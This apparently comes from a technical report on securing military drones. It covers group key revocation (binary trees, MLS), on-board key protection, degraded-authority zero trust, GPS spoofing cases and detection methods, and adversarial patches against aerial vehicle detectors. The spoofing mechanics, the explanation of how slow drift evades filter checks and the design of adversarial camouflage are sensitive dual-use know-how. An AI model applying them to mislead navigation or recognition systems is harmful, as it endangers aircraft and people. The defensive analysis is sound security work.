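Lost messages cause trouble on a noisy link because a drone must receive each new key before it can decrypt the next. The drone that shared the lowest key with the captured one needs ten messages in a row, so if one message in ten is lost, it has only a 35% chance of receiving them all at the first attempt. The controller can instead send each branch all its new keys in one message. This takes ten messages, of which each drone needs only one, but they contain nearly twice as many bytes.

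Wallner and colleagues also considered a scheme that needs just one short, unencrypted message to exclude a drone. Each drone stores a secret number for every drone except itself. To exclude drone 20, the controller announces the exclusion, and the others combine the old group key with drone 20's number to compute a new one. Drone 20 can't do this because it never had its own number. But if the enemy also captures drone 31, each captured drone holds the other's number, so the enemy can compute every new key.

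| Arrangement | Keys on each drone | Messages to exclude one drone of 1,024 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fleet key | 1 | No safe way by radio | One capture exposes the whole fleet |
| Group key plus a separate key for each drone | 2 | 1,023 | Slow in a large group |
| Group key plus a secret number for every other drone | 1,024 | 1 | Two captured drones can defeat it |
| Binary tree | 11 | 19 | The controller knows every key |

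The tree also suits military units, because a platoon's drones can share a branch and use its key for their own traffic. If the enemy captures eight drones that share a branch, the controller can cut off the whole branch with 13 messages.

A group key proves only that a message came from somebody in the group. An enemy with the key from one captured drone could pose as the commander. Orders therefore need a digital signature or authentication with the separate key that each drone shares with its controller.

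### How Messaging Layer Security removes a member

The controller in this tree is a tempting target because an enemy who captures it gets every key. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* (RFC 9420), a 2023 internet standard by Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, describes a tree that needs no controller. MLS was designed for group chat.

In MLS, each branching point has a key pair instead of a single shared key. Every member can know the public keys, but only the members below a branching point can know its private key. Any member can therefore encrypt a secret for a whole branch without belonging to it. MLS divides a group's history into epochs, and in each epoch the current members share a secret from which they derive their message keys.

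To remove a captured drone, another member broadcasts a Commit, the message that ends one epoch and starts the next. The Commit carries fresh secrets, encrypted for branches that together cover everybody except the captured drone. According to Barnes and colleagues, this takes log(N) encryptions for a group of N members, or ten for a group of 1,024. This assumes that all the branching points have keys. In a group that one member has just set up, many don't, so the sender must encrypt separately for members below those points.

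Quantum-resistant algorithms would make the message much larger. ML-KEM-1024 public keys and ciphertexts are 1,568 bytes each, so ten levels would need at least 31,360 bytes, or 26 seconds at 9,600 bit/s, before signatures. The older tree needs only shared-key encryption once the drones have their own keys, so its messages would still take one second.

MLS also lets any member remove any other unless the application forbids it. An enemy with a captured drone's keys could remove uncaptured drones or add his own device. If only the ground station can change the membership, he can't do this, but a swarm that has lost contact with the station can't remove the captured drone either. A designer could require several drones to agree on a removal, which would work as long as enough uncaptured drones were in contact with each other.

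Dietz, Davis and Hale (2023), in *Utilizing the Messaging Layer Security Protocol in a Lossy Communications Aerial Swarm*, tested MLS in simulation and on physical drones. According to *Multi-Device Security Application for Unmanned Surface and Aerial Systems* (2024), that work focused on whether small devices could handle the encryption. In the 2024 paper, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School used a draft version of MLS to connect an unmanned boat to a ScanEagle reconnaissance drone over military mesh radio. They used a real boat but substituted a virtual machine for the drone, partly because they lacked permission to fly.

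They concluded that MLS was viable for such systems, but their software could not handle steps that happened out of order. If a drone sent a message before everyone in the group had finished changing keys, it could lose its connection to the group. The researchers used TCP, which resends lost packets, to avoid this. Jamming the radio link would make it much harder for TCP to prevent the problem.

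### Drones that miss a key change

Suppose a drone loses contact during epoch 41. The group removes another member that was captured, which starts epoch 42, then changes keys twice more to reach epoch 44. When the drone returns, it can't read messages from epoch 44 until it processes the three Commits it missed, in order, so somebody must have stored them. Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues explain in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* that no two members have to be online at the same time, but the system must deliver messages reliably. A drone whose stored keys are lost or damaged can rejoin as a new member and remove its old entry.

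Removing a captured drone from the group protects only the members that have received notice of the removal. Until the cut-off drone catches up, it still has the keys for epoch 41 and treats the captured drone as a member. If the enemy contacts it before the group does, the enemy can send it messages that it will accept.

The missing drone also endangers the others, because its old keys may decrypt traffic the enemy recorded. Barnes and colleagues advise groups to evict members that have been offline for too long. But a silent drone may be jammed, crashed or captured, and the group usually can't tell which. Evicting silent drones quickly lets a jammer force healthy ones out of the group, while waiting gives a captor longer to use the keys.

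Jamming can also split a group in two. If each half then issues its own Commit, the halves end up with different keys and can't decrypt each other's messages, because MLS requires all members to agree on a single Commit for each epoch. Beurdouche and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for choosing between rival Commits, with each member keeping the previous keys for a short time in case it has to switch to the other Commit. That works for ordinary network delays. If half a swarm is out of contact for an hour, the drones must either keep the old keys that long, while the enemy might capture a drone and the keys on it, or set up the group again afterwards.

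### Forward secrecy and recovery after compromise

Forward secrecy keeps messages sent before a capture secret even if the enemy later obtains the drone's current keys. Post-compromise security restores the secrecy of new messages after an enemy has stolen keys.

Short-lived keys can provide forward secrecy if the drones delete each old key. Both ends can compute the next key from the current one:

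K₂ = H(K₁), K₃ = H(K₂), and so on

H is a one-way function, so nobody can feasibly work backwards from K₃ to K₂. If the drones change keys every ten minutes, an enemy who captures one after three hours can decrypt at most ten minutes of recorded traffic. In a group, this works only if every member deletes its old keys.

An enemy who has K₃ can compute K₄ and every later key, so changing keys this way doesn't provide recovery. Recovery requires a fresh secret that he can't compute. In MLS, a member replaces its own key pair, and a Commit message then sends the group's new secrets encrypted with the new public key. Barnes and colleagues expect members to do this every few hours or days. The protection starts only when the other members process the Commit, so an enemy who can block it can delay recovery.

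Recovery works if the enemy copied the keys and then lost access, for example after a technician removed malware from a ground station. If the enemy still has a working drone, they can take part in every key update, so the group has to remove that drone. They may still be able to use its signing key to rejoin a group that admits newcomers automatically. Barnes and colleagues suggest requiring newcomers to know a second secret, but a captured drone might well contain that too.

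### Protecting the keys inside the drone

A group can't remove a captured drone until somebody notices the loss. Until then, the drone's hardware has to keep its keys from the captor. This usually relies on a root of trust, a protected hardware component that holds keys and checks that nobody has changed the software.

OWASP's *Drone Security Cheat Sheet* describes secure boot, in which the drone starts with a small program that nobody can alter after manufacture. This program verifies the signature on the next program before running it, and each later program does the same. The drone should also refuse older software, even if validly signed, because it may contain known flaws.

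Measured boot records what the drone loaded at each step of startup. In remote attestation, the ground station sends a random number, and the drone's root of trust signs that number together with the record. The station compares the record with the expected one and can withhold mission keys if they differ. The random number stops an enemy from replaying an old response.

These checks confirm that a drone is running its original software, but not who has the drone, so a captured drone with unaltered software passes all of them. The enemy may not need to extract the keys. If they can switch the drone on and control its inputs, the original software may decrypt and sign messages for them.

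One remedy is to send the drone its mission keys just before take-off and hold them only in memory that loses its contents without power. But a drone that restarts in flight, out of radio range, can't get its keys back.

Keys in ordinary storage, such as the memory card that PX4 uses, are easier to steal. Encrypting the storage helps only if the decryption key is somewhere safer. Since nobody is on board to type a password, that key also has to be stored on the drone, preferably inside the root of trust.

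An enemy with a laboratory can also measure the chip's power use while it handles a key, disturb its voltage so that it skips a check, or open it and probe the circuits. Good chips make these attacks slow and expensive, but designers shouldn't assume that any chip will resist them indefinitely. An enemy who has captured several drones of the same type can practise on some of them first.

Some hardware erases its keys when it detects an opened case or an abnormal voltage. The sensors need power, so an enemy may try to disable them first. A hard landing could also set them off by mistake, leaving a working drone without secure contact with its operator. A simpler option is to store the keys in memory that needs power to keep its contents, though the contents can last for a while after the power goes, especially in the cold.

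It therefore makes sense to limit what an enemy can do with a captured drone's keys. If the keys work for only one two-hour mission and take a week to extract, they will have expired before the enemy can use them to send commands. With forward secrecy, the enemy also can't decrypt most of the traffic it recorded.

### Zero trust without a connection

Zero trust means that a device never accepts a message just because of the network it arrives on. *UAS Cybersecurity*, advice from CISA, the US government's civilian cyber agency, describes it as continuous verification of all network access and transactions across a drone's devices. In an office, a central service can check each request against the sender's identity, device state and current permissions. Zero trust can also limit what an enemy gains from a captured drone. For example, a scout drone's credentials might allow it to send photographs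 but not orders.

A drone at the front may be unable to reach the central service. It can still check signatures, expiry dates and stored rules, but it can't find out whether headquarters revoked another drone's credentials an hour ago. If it refuses every credential it can't confirm, jamming stops the group from working together, but if it accepts any that pass its own checks, stolen ones keep working until they expire.

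In *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, Campbell (2026) proposes a way to manage keys when drones are cut off or captured. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and he built no prototype. By his account, the Defense Department's Zero Trust Strategy requires all the department's information systems to reach a basic "Target Level" by fiscal year 2027, and a later memorandum, DTM 25-003, governs how the department implements the strategy. For weapons, he cites Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that are robust enough to minimise failures leading to unintended engagements. Campbell argues that existing zero-trust frameworks don't explain how to keep verifying credentials once the verification service is unreachable.

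He suggests reducing a drone's authority the longer it goes without verification. Before the mission, command, legal and safety staff sign a package of rules, which the drone enforces by itself. For the first 24 hours offline, it may do everything the package allows. After that it may no longer recommend engagements, and after 48 hours it must also stop actively classifying targets. After 72 hours it may only protect itself and transmit a beacon.

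An enemy could try to restore the drone's authority by turning back its clock. Campbell's design therefore needs a tamper-evident clock and protected counters that only go up. He writes that a drone without a hardware root of trust shouldn't rely on the scheme for security-critical decisions. If the clock fails and resets to 1970, the drone must drop to zero authority.

The suggested times don't suit every mission. Many small drones fly for only minutes or hours, so a captured one would keep its full authority while its keys were most useful. Planners can shorten the limits, but then an enemy needs less jamming time to disable a healthy drone. One of Campbell's examples is a ground sensor on a 30-day mission. Under his standard schedule, an enemy who jammed it continuously for three days would reduce it to a beacon.

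## How can an agent detect false satellite navigation signals?

A drone that loses its operator's signal usually keeps navigating by satellite. Without a military receiver, it shares no secret key with the satellites, so it can't authenticate their signals the way it authenticates commands.

### How a receiver computes its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time on its atomic clock. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is much cheaper, which adds the same error to every measurement. For satellite i, the measured distance is

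ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the receiver's clock error. Three coordinates and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. An error of one microsecond in a signal's arrival time changes the distance by 300 metres.

The signals travel about 20,000 km and arrive weaker than the background noise. A receiver can find them only because each satellite spreads its signal with a known pseudo-random code, as in the spread-spectrum radios described earlier. The codes and message formats of the civil signals are public so that any manufacturer can build a receiver. Anyone can therefore generate signals that look genuine, and a nearby transmitter needs very little power to be stronger than the real ones. If the false arrival times are consistent with each other, the receiver computes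 whatever position the spoofer chose.

Such interference is now routine in some regions. The European Commission (2025) reported that a growing number of users, including some in civil aviation, were experiencing daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres, often without realising it. The Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East were particularly affected. In 2026 Lloyd's List Intelligence, a company that tracks ships, saw the most intense signs of spoofing in the Black Sea, the Sea of Azov, Russia's Baltic and Arctic ports, and the Red Sea near Sudan. It also reported that spoofing had become harder to detect over the previous year. A drone that compares each position with the previous one should detect a sudden error of hundreds of kilometres, but an error that grows by a metre a second is much harder to detect.

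### The White Sands demonstration

On 19 June 2012, a University of Texas team tested spoofing on a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as a Hornet Mini, a ten-pound aircraft of a type that police forces used. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground, and the spoofer was on a hilltop 620 metres away.

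The false signals initially matched the real ones at the drone's antenna, so its receiver switched to them without a visible break. The team then made the reported position drift. The autopilot flew the opposite way to compensate, which moved the drone away from its hovering point while its position estimate showed it returning there. In the last three demonstrations, the false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so it dropped towards the ground. The drone measured its height with an altimeter, but the false signals still misled it because its navigation software used the satellite-derived vertical speed to predict the next height.

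The researchers claimed only short-term control of the drone. To steer it, the spoofer's operator needed to know its true position to within a metre or so at every moment, and a safety pilot stood by to stop it from drifting out of control. The researchers concluded that making a drone crash by spoofing is fairly easy but that steering it precisely is difficult.

Shepard and colleagues wrote that they flew the drone as sold, but its manufacturer, Adaptive Flight, said in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) that a mode for flying without GPS had been turned off because the test was meant for a drone that relied on GPS. The demonstration therefore shows what can happen to a drone that depends on civil GPS, but not whether the manufacturer's GPS-free mode would have helped.

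*Evaluation of Smart Grid and Civilian UAV Vulnerability to GPS Spoofing Attacks* reports that, at the same range, the team also took control of the time reported by a GPS clock used in power grids. Many drones also set their clocks by satellite, so a spoofer could make them reject genuine commands that carry signed timestamps.

### Iran's capture of an RQ-170

In early December 2011 the United States lost an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone that the CIA was flying near the Afghan-Iranian border. Iran showed a largely intact aircraft on television. President Obama later acknowledged that the drone was American and asked for it back. How it came down remains disputed.

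Iran's government said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's links to its operators, which caused it to fly home on autopilot, and had then fed it false GPS coordinates so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials said only that they had lost control of the aircraft, though one, speaking anonymously, said there was no indication that hostile fire had brought it down.

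Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable". The drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely difficult to imitate, and some American engineers said that it navigated mainly by inertial sensors. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civil ones, if the drone was programmed to fall back on civil GPS. Nobody has publicly shown that it was. Designers should still avoid that fallback, or at least treat a position from civil signals as unverified, because otherwise an enemy can remove the protection of the encrypted signal by jamming it.

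### Encrypted military signals

A military GPS signal uses a spreading code generated from a secret key, so an enemy without the key can't generate a matching signal. Older American and allied receivers keep the key in a tamper-resistant part called a SAASM (Selective Availability Anti-Spoofing Module). BAE Systems (2026), a manufacturer, says it has delivered these modules to more than 45 countries and that armed forces have deployed over 650,000 of its older handheld receivers since 2004.

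The US began developing the newer signal, M-code, in 1999 because of concerns that the earlier signals, including the encrypted one, were vulnerable to jamming and spoofing. Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code’s tunnel?* (2026) reports that the first satellite able to broadcast it was launched in 2005 and that the Pentagon had hoped to start using it across the armed forces in 2009. The receivers took much longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimates that the forces could need up to a million receivers for some 700 weapon systems. By July 2026 the Army had fielded nearly 4,000, mostly for vehicles and soldiers on foot.

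The ground system is late as well. The Pentagon cancelled OCX, the programme meant to provide full control of M-code, on 17 April 2026 after spending about $6.27 billion, according to Inside GNSS's *Space Force Terminates GPS Next Generation Ground Control Program After $6.27 Billion* (2026). It is instead upgrading the older control system, which already provides a core M-code service. According to The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented* (2026), the GAO reported in October 2026 that some aircraft and ground vehicles may not be fully equipped with modernised navigation until the 2040s or later. The GAO also expects some bombs and missiles to get M-code before the aircraft and ships that launch them. Since the launcher usually gives the weapon its starting position, an old receiver on the launcher could undermine a new one on the weapon.

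Only one of the Army's uncrewed aircraft, the large MQ-1C Gray Eagle, will get M-code. An Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense that limits on size, weight and power mean small drones "require other solutions". The Gray Eagle's receiver card initially fell short of the accuracy requirement, which the Pentagon relaxed after the Army judged the accuracy sufficient. *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, a review by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), records that Army special operations forces tested the card on the aircraft in September 2025. The office planned to classify its full results, so the public record doesn't show how well the card resisted spoofing.

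Putting military receivers on cheap drones would also give the enemy many more chances to capture a secret key.

### How Galileo authenticates its messages

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, lets any receiver authenticate its navigation messages without storing a secret. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) releases each key only after the receiver has stored the message that the key protects.

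1. Galileo's operators compute a chain of keys backwards, so that K₁ = H(K₂), K₂ = H(K₃) and so on, where H is a one-way function. They publish a digital signature that vouches for the start of the chain.
2. A satellite broadcasts its navigation message with a short tag computed from, say, K₅, which is still secret.
3. About 30 seconds later, it broadcasts K₅.
4. The receiver applies H to K₅ and checks that the result is K₄, which it has already verified. It then uses K₅ to check the stored message against its tag.

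Once K₅ is public, anyone can compute tags with it, but by then the receiver no longer accepts new messages protected by K₅. The receiver therefore needs to get the approximate time from another source. An enemy who could set the receiver's clock back by several minutes could forge messages with keys that the satellites had already released.

OSNMA suits small aircraft well because a captured drone with an OSNMA receiver gives the enemy no secret key. A public test phase began in November 2021 and the service became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. Most announced uses so far are civilian. The centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that since December 2025 all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must have a tachograph (a device that records driving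 times) with OSNMA. Romania also requires authenticated positioning on its new patrol vessels. The centre plans to add authentication for GPS navigation data, because civil GPS signals still have no operational signature, although Shepard and colleagues recommended one in 2012.

### Why genuine signals sent late can pass

OSNMA authenticates the message, but a receiver computes its position from the signals' arrival times. An enemy can receive a genuine signal and rebroadcast it slightly later. The unchanged message still has a valid tag, but the delay makes the satellite seem farther away than it is.

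If a repeater delays all the satellites' signals by the same amount, the extra delay becomes part of the receiver's computed clock error b, and the computed position is that of the repeater's antenna. More elaborate equipment could delay each satellite's signal separately to produce a different position. Rebroadcasting also works in principle against encrypted military signals, because the enemy can record and retransmit them without the key.

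A receiver can look for an unexplained jump in its clock error. Suppose the route through a repeater is 10 km longer than the direct one, which delays the signal by about 33 microseconds. If the receiver's clock drifts by at most one microsecond per second, the jump is obvious one second after a good position fix. After a minute of jamming, however, the clock could be off by 60 microseconds, so a 33-microsecond jump would be within its possible drift.

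Galileo is testing a second service that authenticates the ranging signal, whose arrival time the receiver measures. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that the satellites spread one of their signals with an encrypted code, and that users download sections of this code in advance, locked with OSNMA keys the satellites have not yet released. A drone would record the signal in flight, wait for the key, unlock the matching section and search the recording for it. A spoofer couldn't generate the code beforehand but could still delay a genuine signal, so the drone would also need the clock check. Tests on the first satellites began in December 2025, and the service was still in preparation in July 2026.

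### Comparing the measurement with a prediction

A drone can also check whether a reported position makes sense given where it was a moment ago. Its navigation filter, a program that combines the sensors, uses the last position and the inertial measurements to predict the next one. When a satellite position arrives, the filter computes

d² = (p − p̂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (p − p̂)

where p is the measured position, p̂ the predicted one, and S the covariance matrix, which describes how large a gap between the two to expect in each direction. Dividing by the expected error means that a 30-metre gap counts for less when the prediction is poor. If the expected error is the same on all three axes and the axes are independent, the formula becomes

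d² = (Δx² + Δy² + Δz²) / σ²

where σ is the standard error on one axis. If the errors are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom and exceeds 16.27 only once in 1,000 updates, so the filter can reject any measurement that scores higher.

With σ at 5 metres, a sudden jump of 30 metres on one axis scores 900/25 = 36, and the filter rejects it. A drift of 1 metre per update scores 1/25 = 0.04. If the filter accepts each false position and predicts the next position from it, every step scores 0.04. At one update a second, the position is off by 600 metres after ten minutes, and the filter has raised no alarm.

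The more weight the filter gives each satellite measurement, the more closely it follows a drift. If it moves a fifth of the way towards each new position, the gap settles at 5 metres, for a score of 1. If the inertial sensors are good enough for the filter to move only a twenty-fifth of the way, the gap would settle at 25 metres, for a score of 25, so the filter raises an alarm after about 40 updates.

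Designers can also test the average of many gaps, because random errors tend to cancel out but a steady drift doesn't. Over 500 updates, a constant 1-metre gap scores 1/(25/500) = 20, which is above the threshold. But by then the false position is 500 metres off. Real satellite errors also often persist for minutes, so they cancel out less than this calculation assumes.

Lowering the threshold would catch smaller jumps but cause more false alarms. Even at a threshold of 16.27, a filter that runs five times a second would raise a false alarm about every 200 seconds in normal flight, so designers may want the drone to require several high scores before treating the signal as hostile.

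### Checking the signal and its direction

The receiver can examine the radio signal itself. A power meter detects a spoofer that drowns out the real satellites, but Shepard and colleagues warn that it will typically miss one whose signal is only slightly stronger than theirs. In that case the real signals are still present, and the receiver can look for the distortion they cause when it compares the incoming signal with the expected code. Reflections from buildings and the ground cause similar distortion, especially when the receiver is moving, so this check can raise false alarms.

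Direction is harder to fake. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single spoofer sends all its signals from one place. Two antennas a distance d apart receive the same wave at slightly different points in its cycle, a phase difference of

Δφ = 2π · d · cos θ / λ

where θ is the angle between the incoming signal and the line joining the antennas, and λ is the wavelength, about 19 cm for the main civil signal. With the antennas half a wavelength apart, a signal travelling along the line between them gives a difference of 180 degrees and a signal from the side gives none. If eight supposed satellites all give the same difference, the signals almost certainly come from one transmitter.

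An array can also combine its antennas' outputs to cancel signals from a chosen direction, which helps against jamming as well. With four antennas, it can cancel signals from up to three directions. The antennas must be roughly 10 cm apart, and the extra electronics add weight and cost, which is a problem for a drone that an army expects to lose. An enemy could also place several transmitters in different directions, though coordinating them would be difficult.

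### Inertial sensors and maps

Inertial sensors receive no radio signals, so an enemy can't jam or spoof them by radio. Their weakness is drift. If an accelerometer has a constant error a, called a bias, the position error after time t is

½ · a · t²

A bias of one milli-g, a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, is about 0.0098 m/s². After a minute it produces an error of ½ × 0.0098 × 60² ≈ 18 metres. The table also shows the error for a bias ten times smaller.

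| Time without an outside position fix | Bias of 1 milli-g | Bias of 0.1 milli-g |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.05 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 1.8 m |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 180 m |
| 20 minutes | 7.1 km | 710 m |

Errors in measuring the drone's tilt have a similar effect. If the drone misjudges its tilt by 0.06 degrees, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity appears as sideways acceleration. While satellite signals are good, the filter can estimate and correct these errors. If the filter has been accepting false positions, its corrections may be wrong, and inertial navigation will then be poor when the drone needs it.

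Drift also weakens the chi-squared test. Suppose jamming has blocked the satellites for ten minutes and the standard error has grown to 1.8 km on each axis. The threshold corresponds to √16.27 ≈ 4 standard errors, so the filter would accept any position within about 7.3 km of its prediction. The false position from the first section, five kilometres to the east, would pass. A drone leaving a jammed area should therefore treat the first satellite signals it receives as suspect.

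A drone can find its position without a radio signal by matching camera images to a map. The software uses the drone's height and tilt to convert the camera image into a view from straight above, compares it with many places on a stored satellite image and picks the best match. It searches around the position estimated by the inertial sensors. If the drift in that estimate grows from 18 metres to 1.8 km, the search area becomes 10,000 times larger, which makes it more likely that another field or road junction looks similar. Matching works best where the ground has distinctive features. It can fail over water, snow or forest, in fog, or where shelling has changed the ground since the satellite image was taken. An enemy can also try to deceive the camera, as the next section explains.

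If a drone's camera and satellite receiver disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third source, such as inertial navigation over a short period, can help identify the faulty one, provided the filter hasn't already used the false signals to correct the inertial estimate. According to The Vanguard USA, American forces are also working on low-orbit satellites and automated observations of the sun, moon and stars, though the GAO considers these efforts fragmented.

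### Learned detectors

Engineers can also train a neural network to recognise unusual flight patterns. Seibo reports on a system that Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Pengcheng Laboratory published in 2025. An LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, learned from flight logs to predict a drone's movement over the next few moments. A second stage decides whether the difference between the predicted and reported motion indicates spoofing. In a simulation on 30,000 flight segments, the system was right 98.4% of the time. It also reduced the distance drones strayed off course by 26% compared with other methods.

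Those figures come entirely from simulated attacks, and tests with real radio spoofers were still only planned. A simulation includes only the kinds of drift, wind and sensor error that its makers thought of. A real enemy can choose a slower drift, and a damaged propeller or a strong gust may produce motion that was not in the network's training data.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common spoofing is. Suppose the detector correctly classifies 98.4% of both spoofed and normal segments, and that one segment in 1,000 is spoofed. In 100,000 segments, it would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks but also raise about 1,600 false alarms, so only 6% of its alarms would be real. Near the front, where half the segments might be spoofed, more than 98% of its alarms would be real. So even if the detector performed as well in the field as in the simulation, it could raise too many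 false alarms to be useful where spoofing is rare.

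## How can target recognition be deceived, and which defences work?

A drone that has lost its satellite signal may need its camera to find its position as well as its targets. An enemy who can't jam the camera can still change what is in front of it. Sometimes a net over a vehicle is enough to prevent recognition. A more technical method is to use an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model misclassifies it. According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a tiny alteration can change the output of almost any undefended model. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model's training, as he would to plant a hidden trigger (see the next section).

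### Why a small change can alter the answer

Take a very simple model that multiplies every number in an image by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the answer is "truck". A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each number with a positive weight by 0.004, about one brightness level out of 256, and lowers the others by the same amount. Nobody would notice the difference, but the total changes by

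150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 6

Random noise of the same strength would typically change the total by only about 0.016, because most of its effects cancel out, whereas the attacker's changes all push the total the same way. Neural networks are much more complicated than this sum, but they often respond to very small changes in roughly the same way.

In general, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

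maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r

where x is the image, y its correct label, f_θ the trained model and L the error that training tries to make small. The limit r keeps the change inconspicuous.

An attacker rarely has access to the image inside a drone's computer, so he usually has to alter the scene instead. One way is to put an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern, on or near an object. He can change the colours as much as he likes, but only within the patch.

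### Why attacks are harder outdoors

The attacker has to print the patch before he knows how the drone will see it, so he looks for a pattern that works on average over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. Such a pattern is usually weaker under any one set of conditions than a pattern made only for those conditions.

Distance alone can defeat a patch. A patch that is 60 pixels wide in an image taken from 60 metres is only six pixels wide from 600 metres with the same lens, too few to show its fine pattern. *VFACamou* (2026) states that changing light weakens patterns designed for constant light, and that people easily notice many of them. Many patterns also need colours that are hard to reproduce in pigments and textiles, according to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), whose method rearranges the shapes in an ordinary camouflage palette.

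The attacker also needs to know something about the model. If he has a copy, he can calculate how each pixel of the patch should change. Otherwise, he has to design the patch on a different model and hope that it also works on the target's. This is another reason to encrypt a drone's storage. An army that recovers an unencrypted computing module, as Ukraine did after the Zaporizhzhia strike, may be able to test patches on the enemy's model.

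### Patches on vehicles seen from the air

*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) argues that patches could be useful as military camouflage. Drones collect more images than people can inspect, so a detector picks out objects for an operator to check. If the detector misses a vehicle, the operator never looks at it. A patch might cause the detector to miss a vehicle while covering only part of it, whereas a large object under a camouflage net may still have a recognisable outline.

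Most of the evidence comes from patches that researchers pasted digitally into existing images. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, did this with overhead pictures of cars. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and labels objects. A designed patch on the roof cut mAP from 56.2 to 6.0, but a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20.0, so most of the drop may have come from covering the roof. The designed patch had a clearer advantage in lowering the detector's confidence, which it cut by 73%, compared with 29% for the random one.

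In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested their printed patches outdoors on three civilian cars. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The roof patches measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. The table shows how much of the detector's usual confidence remained when the cars were stationary.

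| Car | Place | Light | Confidence remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Street | Shade | 20% |
| White | Street | Sun | 29% |
| Grey | Street | Sun | 25% |
| Blue | Car park | Shade | 21% |
| Grey | Car park | Sun | 51% |
| White | Car park | Sun | 75% |

Suppose the detector normally gives the white car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5. The patch would reduce the score to about 0.26 in the sunny street, hiding the car, but only to about 0.67 in the sunny car park, where the detector would still report the car.

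Du and colleagues also laid patterned strips on the ground around the cars. In digital tests in the street, the strips lowered confidence by 81%, compared with 71% for the roof patches, but outdoors the strips did worse. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint misalign the strips with the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it.

The outdoor figures in Woo and Lee's paper come from Du and colleagues, so the two papers report only one field test. The attackers in that test had the detector and designed each patch using pictures of the place where they would use it. An enemy in the field would usually have neither. Other physical tests have used miniatures. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale models of a car, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) also ran its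 physical experiments at reduced scale.

### Are nets, smoke and decoys better?

A patch meant to hide a vehicle can reveal it. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, trained a second detector to look for patches and ran it on drone images with 24 patch designs pasted in. The patches reduced the vehicle detector's average score from 0.55 to 0.38 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the patch detector scored 0.68. On average, the patches were 24% easier to detect than the unpatched vehicles. The patch detector almost completely missed two black-and-white patches, scoring 0.13 and 0.12, probably because they looked unlike the ten patches it had learned from. An enemy with a new design might also evade it.

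Ordinary camouflage also affects detectors, and soldiers can use it without knowing anything about the model. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on similar pictures but only 56.8 on real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage (material designed to conceal a vehicle from several kinds of sensor). Most of the photographs were ground-level close-ups in which the vehicles remained clearly visible, and the detector mainly struggled to tell similar types apart. The result therefore doesn't show that a net would hide a tank from a drone.

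Disguise has also been used in combat. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) cites confirmed attacks in which Houthi forces in Yemen used fishing boats as camouflage, some with dummies on board. Reifschneider also tested adversarial patches on images of uncrewed attack boats. The patches hid a boat from the detector in at most 29% of attempts, and none of the 420 combinations he tried made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless. A boat that looks like a fishing boat is labelled harmless without the attacker needing to know anything about the model.

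Smoke and decoys also don't depend on one model's quirks. Thick smoke blocks the view for any model, although it soon disperses and shows that something is there. A decoy relies on the model working properly, because a good copy of a truck should be labelled "truck". The claim that these methods are cheaper and more reliable than patches is therefore plausible, but it is unproven because neither Van Etten nor Stein and colleagues tested smoke or decoys or compared costs. A commander who has nets would have little reason to replace them with patches, but could add a patch to a vehicle that the nets can't cover completely.

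### FlyTrap and the patterned umbrella

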